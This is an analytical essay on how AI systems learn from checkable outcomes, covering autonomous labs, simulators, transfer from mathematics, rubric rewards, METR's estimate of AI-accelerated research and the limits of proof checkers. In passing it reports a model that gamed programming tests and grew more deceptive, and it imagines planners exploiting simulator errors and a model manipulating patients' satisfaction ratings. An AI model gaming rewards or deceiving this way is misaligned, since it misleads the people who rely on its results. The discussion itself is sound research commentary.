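OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model proposed reaction mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, the laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to propose more. The cost of producing the protein fell by 40%.

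Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that a task such as designing the best experiment has no right answer to check against. The researchers made checking easier by choosing a protein that glows green, which gave a fast, clear signal. That choice also limited what the study could show. The Decoder reports that in a test on twelve other proteins, a common laboratory method could detect only six. People also had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedures.

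Human help is common even in laboratories that researchers call autonomous. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a session in which an agent searched for a liquid whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65°. The agent designed and ran the experiments and diagnosed faults, but an operator intervened with 11 messages and approved its repairs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that much of a laboratory's autonomy comes from reliable scheduling software, calibrated instruments and procedures for handling errors, not from the language model.

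### Choosing a design or training a model

A laboratory result can identify a good design without making the AI any better at designing. The dye-mixing system found a useful recipe for the right colour, but Claude's weights stayed the same. ASPIRE keeps more of what it learns, because its notes help with later tasks, but its language model doesn't change either. The binding measurements could be used to train a later model, though that would be a separate step.

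Physical results can also train a model directly. Li and colleagues describe a real robot arm that learned by reinforcement from the scores of RoboReward, a vision-language model trained to judge robot attempts. Its success at picking up and placing objects rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% when people gave the rewards. Imperfect rewards can therefore still improve a robot's performance a lot, although better ones improve it more.

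Training a model usually takes far more test results than choosing a design does. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made 512 attempts in each training step, so Anthropic's 1,320 proteins would have been enough for fewer than three steps. One robot-testing system ran about 850 attempts in 24 hours with only three human interventions. At that rate, it would need 17 years to match R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts. A thousand such systems could do it in about a week. A measurement of how tightly a protein binds also carries more information than a single pass or fail. Even so, developers have a strong reason to look for a cheaper source of results.

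### Simulators and world models

A simulator calculates what would happen from equations and settings. A world model learns to predict what would happen from examples. Either can be written as

next state = M(current state, action)

so a planner can try out an action in M before taking it in reality. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey world models that make their predictions in text, such as the page a website will show after a click. They report that such models can predict a single step with about 99% accuracy in well-structured settings.

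Small errors accumulate, however. If a model builds on its own predictions and each step is 99% likely to be right, all 50 steps will be right only about 60% of the time, as in a 50-step proof. A planner may also favor plans that depend on the simulator's errors. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts that 99 delivery routes take an hour, but predicts that another takes ten minutes because its map is missing a wall. A planner looking for the fastest route will choose the one through the wall.

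Errors can also make a planner too cautious. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict what would happen when a simulated robot pushed a cube past an object. At first, its estimates of the chance of an accident were off by an average of only 2.4 percentage points. They then trained it further on comparisons in which a judge chose which of two described outcomes was closer to what had happened.

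This made the model much worse, even though the judge was always truthful. Suppose the cube reaches its target safely, and the judge has to choose between "it stopped short" and "it fell off the table". The judge picks "it stopped short" because that is closer to the truth, so training raises the probability the model assigns to that outcome, even if it never happens. The trained model assigned 33 to 43 percentage points of probability to outcomes that none of the 80 simulated variations of a situation had produced. Its estimates of danger rose, so a planner with a fixed safety limit rejected safe pushes.

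The practical loss was modest, about 3 percentage points of utility per decision, and came mostly from physically impossible outcomes. Training on the same comparisons with a method that accounted for the judge's rule avoided the problem. Still, the experiment shows that feedback based on real outcomes can damage a world model if the training method relies on a wrong assumption about how that feedback was produced.

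Tests on real machines can reveal errors that don't appear in simulation. Li and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that learned to walk in simulation but didn't move forward in reality. A later method improved the training goal and varied physical conditions such as friction during practice, so the robot couldn't depend on one setting. The best version from this method walked at 1.83 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for a version designed by people.

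In robotic endoscopy, where a robot guides a camera through the body, a control method that looked promising on recorded data failed all 16 physical insertion attempts. A coding agent then used the outcomes of physical attempts to improve its programs, and successes rose from 2 to 17 out of 21 over four generations.

### The big world hypothesis

In a conversation with Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed argue that no simulator can be enough. They set out the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents with complicated minds. Any model of the world must therefore leave most of it out, so an agent has to keep learning about the part it is in.

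On this view, more simulated data doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to decide what to simulate. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Experts would have to work out how the echoes behave before they could produce useful training data, whereas a drone learning from its own flights could discover this itself. Sutton adds that a simulation would miss details such as wear in the motors.

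The interviewers objected that several self-driving car companies had trained their systems mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had probably needed to compare the simulator with real driving and correct it many times, and that few problems would justify that much work. Javed thinks simulation is useful, but wants agents to build their own simulators from experience and correct them when they are wrong.

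The hypothesis is convincing as a claim that no simulator is complete. But an incomplete simulator can still be useful for a particular task, as long as the missing details wouldn't change the decision. An architect, for example, can calculate whether a beam will hold without modelling the people who will walk on it.

Several robot studies support this more favourable view. In one that Li and colleagues describe, a system rebuilt eight real tasks in simulation from a single human demonstration of each. The programs it developed there succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. In another, robots trained on 100 simulated episodes per task, rendered to look like real video, succeeded in 93 of 100 real trials, compared with 84 for robots trained on the same number of episodes in which a person steered the robot. With an unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured light, the scores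 fell to 87 and 46, so the simulated training had prepared the robots better for unfamiliar conditions.

AI can also take over some of the correction that Javed says engineers must do. A system called SimEX builds its tools in simulation, then corrects the simulator with a few physical trials. It needed only about ten minutes of real robot time to learn tasks such as folding a towel. This approach is close to what Javed recommends, and it suggests that simulation and experience work better together than either alone.

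### Would experiments slow AI's self-improvement?

Silver and Sutton suggest that the time physical experiments take may slow AI self-improvement. A system that learns from physical results has to wait for them, however fast it computes.

Suppose a project needs ten rounds, each with one day of design and fourteen days of laboratory work, for a total of 150 days. If an AI cuts the design work to a few minutes, the project still takes about 140 days. In the protein studies, too, laboratory testing still takes weeks, The Next Web reports. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reports that AI had advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on laboratory work.

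An AI could also reduce the number of rounds. If better proposals and more experiments per round cut the ten rounds to four, the project would take about 56 days. *Scaling Science* (2026) proposes networks of laboratory robots that would report their equipment and supplies to a central planner and produce data continuously. Such a network could run many experiments at once, and simulators could rule out poor ones beforehand. But neither could make a crop grow faster or show within a week whether a drug is safe to take for ten years.

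Waiting for experiments is therefore likely to slow AI's progress a lot in medicine and agriculture, and less where experiments are short. These delays are a poor guide to how quickly AI could improve itself, because much of that work consists of writing training programs, running them and testing the results on computers. Those steps also take time and depend on chip manufacturing, but they don't have to wait for cells to grow. An AI could get much better at mathematics and programming, and use those skills to improve its successors, while its medical ideas were still in trials.

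The slowness of physical experiments would matter more if further progress required AI to learn mainly from the physical world, as Silver and Sutton expect. Even then, developers would have good commercial and scientific reasons to speed up the experiments. OpenAI describes repeated experimentation as the bottleneck in much of the life sciences, and says autonomous laboratories exist to remove it.

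## Whether the gains reach questions with no ready check

A laboratory can measure a yield and Lean can check a proof, but nobody can run a test to find out whether a country should have stayed out of a war or which research field deserves ten years of work. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner asks two questions that bear on such tasks. The first is where, besides mathematics and programming, a computer can grade answers to hard problems. The second is how much skill in the graded areas will carry over to other areas.

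People have proposed three ways for the gains to reach questions with no ready check. Reasoning skill might transfer by itself, or developers might turn vague goals into ones that a computer can score. AI might also speed up AI research, whose progress is easier to measure, until that research produces systems that reason better about everything.

These routes are hard to test because we can only show that a model has improved if we can mark its answers. Studies of transfer therefore use questions that nobody marked during training but that an expert or an answer key can mark afterwards. These studies are weaker evidence about questions that nobody can mark.

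### Transfer from mathematics and code

In one of the clearer tests, Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning in 2025. They found that for most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not extend to other fields. They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, using two methods. The versions trained by reinforcement learning generally improved in other fields too, while those trained to imitate written solutions often lost general ability.

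Other training has changed models' behavior beyond the tasks they were trained on. Chandak and colleagues' forecasting model became better calibrated on factual questions that were not part of its training. Bad behavior can also spread. Anthropic's model that gamed programming tests became more likely to deceive in unrelated situations.

The gains that transfer are probably habits, such as trying a special case, noticing a contradiction and going back. These are useful in law or history too, but training on mathematics can also teach a model to trust a long argument as much as a short one. A model trained only on mathematics never loses reward for this, because a mathematical argument with fifty valid steps is as sound as one with two. The habit works badly in history, where premises are often uncertain. If a historical argument needs five independent premises, each 80% likely, the chance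 that all five are true is only about 33%.

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described what might keep superintelligence from arriving by 2036. AI could become extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or training environment, but fail to generalise beyond it. Millidge thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent. John Schulman of Thinking Machines agreed that failure to generalise was the scenario to worry about, and added that models may keep running into areas where their judgment is weak or they can't check themselves well enough.

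### Rubrics and learned judges

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth some points, that a judge applies to an answer. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a child's fever. A rubric might give 5 points for asking the child's age and 7 for listing signs of an emergency, and take away 8 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. An answer that lists the signs but doesn't ask the age scores 7 out of 12, or 58%. A learned judge only has to decide whether each item is present, which is easier than deciding whether the advice is good.

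OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, uses about 48,000 criteria from 262 doctors. The same year, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used rubrics as the reward in training. On HealthBench, their best model scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's single overall rating.

Developers can also combine a learned judge with an answer key. In the method of Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, a model writes G answers to each question. The method ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and uses the judge's score of the reasoning only to order the answers within each group. The answer in place r then gets

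advantage = 2 − 4(r − 1) / (G − 1)

With six answers, the advantages fall from +2 to −2 in steps of 0.8. In an example from the paper, three answers are right, and the answer the judge ranks first is wrong. That answer comes fourth, behind the three right ones, and gets −0.4, whereas ranking by the judge alone would have given it +2.

Pronesti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two medical tasks.

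| Reward | Rating the risk of bias in clinical trials | Medicine and biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.0% | 60.0% |
| Judge's score only | 54.7% | No usable answers |
| Answer key only | 57.7% | 62.7% |
| Both | 59.5% | 65.2% |

They also report that the gains carry over to open-ended medical questions with rubrics. The second route depends on this kind of transfer, although the new questions are still in medicine.

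The method has a weakness on hard questions. If all six answers are wrong, the judge alone determines their order, so the most convincing wrong answer gets +2.

The answer key has limits too. In the first task, the model has to decide whether flaws in a trial could have distorted its results, and the key records what expert reviewers concluded. If reviewers generally overlook some kind of flaw, the model learns to overlook it. Rubrics have the same problem. In 1840, doctors writing a rubric for delivering a baby would probably have given no points for washing their hands. Rubrics could be valuable for spreading good existing judgment very widely, but they are a doubtful way to surpass it.

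### Patel's argument about AI research

A year before this debate, Patel (2025) was sceptical about training on checkable tasks. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he noted that an industry was building practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argued that this approach was "doomed" if developers were close to building a human-like learner.

By November 2026 Patel had changed his mind about how soon AI would match human experts. He now argues that AI is already very good at well-defined problems with a clear check, and that AI research consists largely of such problems. Developers mainly want to know whether a new method makes training more efficient or the model smarter, and they can test this by running it. He concludes that AI will soon match the best human researchers, and that progress will speed up so much that AI will match the best experts in every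 field by 2030.

This argument doesn't require skill in mathematics to transfer directly to other work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. He expects AI researchers to find better learning methods, and he expects systems that use those methods to learn video editing and much else.

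The best outside evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

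METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

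METR calls that guess substantially uncertain, and outsiders can do little to check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR was free to publish its main conclusions. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was also confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration.

METR's finding supports the first half of Patel's argument better than the second. Lorica points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. A company could double its rate of progress on such tasks without its models getting better at choosing a research field or giving career advice.

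The acceleration could also level off. Schulman observed that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times more productive. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, instant coding would at most double their output. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that AI had perhaps a 10–20% chance of producing a very large, rapid acceleration within three years with roughly fixed computing power and data.

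### Is there a good measure of progress?

Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hard part, because someone has to define a measure before a system can improve on it. In her view, most of the work of building general AI is turning fuzzy concepts into goals a system can pursue without gaming them.

Patel answered with several candidate measures. His first is the loss on held-out text, meaning the average −log p penalty on text that the model hasn't trained on. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale:

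perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2, measured with natural logarithms, gives a perplexity of about 7.4, as if the model were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens each time. Developers can measure perplexity automatically, and a model can't lower it by memorising the test text if that text was kept out of its training data.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also favours perplexity, and proposed it as a basis for safety standards that several companies could share, in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss "an excellent research tool" and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning,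 the second stage.

Models with nearly the same loss can therefore differ a lot in ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

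GPT-4.5 clearly has the best loss of the four but only the third-best index score. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, have nearly equal losses, but their index scores rise from 130 to 140.

Kaplan also complains that a developer can shift the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. For example, adding more encyclopedia articles to the training data would lower the loss on an encyclopedia without necessarily improving the model's reasoning.

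Open models show a similar gap. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how fast reasoning models' scores on a general capability index had risen when the base model's perplexity stayed the same. Their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). This suggests that about half of recent progress is not reflected in loss, though Ivanov says the figure may not apply to closed models.

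So held-out loss isn't enough by itself, but Patel also suggests measuring how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. The gains from reinforcement learning did show up in the capability indexes used in these comparisons. But those indexes are built from benchmarks, and as Wu points out, people can only make a benchmark for something they already know how to score.

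Patel's better reply is that learning methods often generalise beyond the measure that led to them. Researchers designed the transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to improve translation, and it also proved good at generating text and images. Developers first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs. These examples are persuasive, but they are the successes that people remember. Many other methods have improved one benchmark and little else, so the examples don't show how often a measured gain generalises.

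Wu also argued that developers need data and practice environments to define good measures. Patel cites an experiment he commissioned, which compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data improved mostly through better filtering and synthetic data, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. This evidence answers Wu's argument for the first stage of training, but it is less convincing for legal work or film editing, where somebody has to know what good work looks like.

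### Proving theorems and asking questions

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, the philosopher Toby Ord grants that AI can now prove important theorems, but sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Calculators and computer algebra took over earlier parts of mathematicians' work, and Ord thinks proof may be the next part to be automated, but not the last.

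A system can't find good questions by trying them all. Ord points out that the statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe. A machine that settled one every microsecond would not reach Erdős's unit distance problem before the stars burned out. People can pick out a few promising questions without generating the rest, but nobody has a good benchmark for that ability or a reward that would train a system to do it.

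Ord also tries to measure how much a question contributes. If a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, the corresponding yes-or-no question already contains 199 of them, and the answer adds one. This count shows how much selection goes into a question, but it is a poor measure of the work. A pointless question of the same length contains as many bits, and OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion tokens to reach the one-bit answer on Navier–Stokes.

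Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions. He also thinks this ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. A mathematician studies a conjecture partly in the hope of finding a new theory, while an AI company is content with a recipe that works, even if nobody knows why. This defends the third route well, but in making the argument Patel concedes Ord's point about the first, since years of progress on proofs have apparently not brought much skill at choosing what to prove. His reply would fail if AI research turned out to need its own equivalent of a new field.

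Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had expressed a similar concern in a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. For a long time the proxy worked well, because a person could hardly solve a famous problem without finding new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify those ideas until students could learn them. If AI companies pursue solutions directly, they may produce proofs without the understanding that used to come with them. A proof checker can't detect this, because it accepts any valid proof, even an impenetrable one.

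Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but says that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested, and that a difficult AI proof might push them to decide what is worth understanding. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, objects that universities have themselves rewarded output for decades by counting papers and citations. Doğan's point is fair, but it supports the medallists' diagnosis, since it suggests the proxy was distorting mathematics before AI.

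### Ideas whose worth takes a century to appear

Group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, shows how slowly a verdict on a new idea can arrive. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson traces it to Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who was studying formulas for solving equations. Lagrange looked at what happens to an expression when its variables trade places. For example, (a + b)(c + d) takes only three different values, however one rearranges the four letters:

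(a + b)(c + d), (a + c)(b + d), (a + d)(b + c)

This is why solving an equation of degree four reduces to solving one of degree three. The same method for degree five would need an expression in five variables that takes only three or four values, and no such expression exists. Lagrange didn't solve the degree-five problem, so a reward for solving it would have given him nothing for asking about symmetry.

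About fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula exists for degree five. Évariste Galois, working on the same question, developed the ideas that became group theory. The French academy rejected his papers, which were hard to follow and incomplete. Mathematicians took roughly a century to agree that his ideas were important, and physicists and cryptographers later found unexpected uses for them. A proof checker would have given the same reward to Abel's proof and to a complete version of Galois's, although Galois's approach led to a new field.

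Human experts failed this test too, so the difficulty is not special to AI. Developers could try a faster substitute, such as rewarding a new definition when it shortens many existing proofs in Lean's library. That would favour ideas that simplify known mathematics, and would probably miss one whose best applications lie in a field that doesn't exist yet. Sanderson doubts that good conjectures will ever have a proper benchmark. He expects to see progress when mathematicians start to say that a model helped them decide what to work on.

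### Rediscovering later science from old texts

Researchers can shorten the wait by testing models on past discoveries, since they already know which ideas turned out to matter. They can train a model only on texts from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. Patel proposes measuring future systems by how fast an AI that has seen nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. No model has passed this test.

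A 1700 cutoff would make the task much harder than Einstein's. Einstein could draw on the theory of electromagnetism and the geometry of curved spaces, both from the nineteenth century, so a cutoff around 1910 would be a fairer test. Old text is also scarce, so a model might fail because it had too little training text. Surviving English books from before 1700 contain perhaps a few billion words, while DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If the model succeeded, researchers would have to check that no modern preface or editor's note in the training text had revealed the answer.

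Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues ran a more modest test of this kind in 2019, on materials that turn heat into electricity. They trained a simple language model on the abstracts of scientific papers published before various cutoff years. The model represented each word as a list of numbers, and they ranked materials by how close the numbers for their names were to those for "thermoelectric". Scientists were about eight times as likely to study a top-50 material for this use within five years of the cutoff as an untried material picked at random.

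The old papers evidently contained clues that scientists had not yet followed up. But the model was finding new members of a category people had already defined, which is far easier than inventing the category. Scientists may also have chosen to study some of the same materials for the same obvious reasons, and studying a material does not mean finding that it works well.

### What would have happened otherwise, and what to value

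Some questions have no outcome that could ever settle them. Suppose a city has 2,000 unemployed people and offers job training to half of them, chosen at random. A year later, 60% of the trained group have jobs, compared with 45% of the others. The trial shows that training raised employment by about 15 percentage points, but not how many people it helped. It may have helped 15% of trainees and harmed nobody, or it may have helped 55% and kept another 40% out of jobs they would otherwise have found. The results would be the same either way, so a model would earn the same reward for predicting them whichever explanation it relied on.

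For a single historical event, there isn't even an average to check against. Nobody can rerun the summer of 1914 without the assassination in Sarajevo. But in a game or a computer program, a researcher can go back to a saved state, change one thing and see what follows. A model could practise on thousands of such cases and might become better at reasoning about causes in general. Historians could judge whether its arguments about 1914 fit the documents, but they couldn't confirm its conclusion.

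Questions of value can remain open even when all the facts are known. Suppose a patient can choose between a treatment that offers six more years with constant fatigue and one that offers four in good health. Better predictions would make those figures more accurate, but two well-informed patients could still choose differently, and no later outcome would show that either was mistaken. A developer could ask patients afterwards how satisfied they were and reward a model for high ratings. That would assume that satisfaction is what matters, and the model could raise it by persuading patients to expect less.

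Training on checkable problems can still improve reasoning about values. Many moral disagreements are partly about facts, such as whether a policy reduces poverty, and outcomes can help settle those. Careful reasoning can also reveal that someone's principles conflict. If a person believes that lying is always wrong and that one must always protect the innocent, a careful reasoner can describe a case in which only a lie would protect an innocent person. The person must then give up or qualify at least one of the principles, but no proof checker can determine which.
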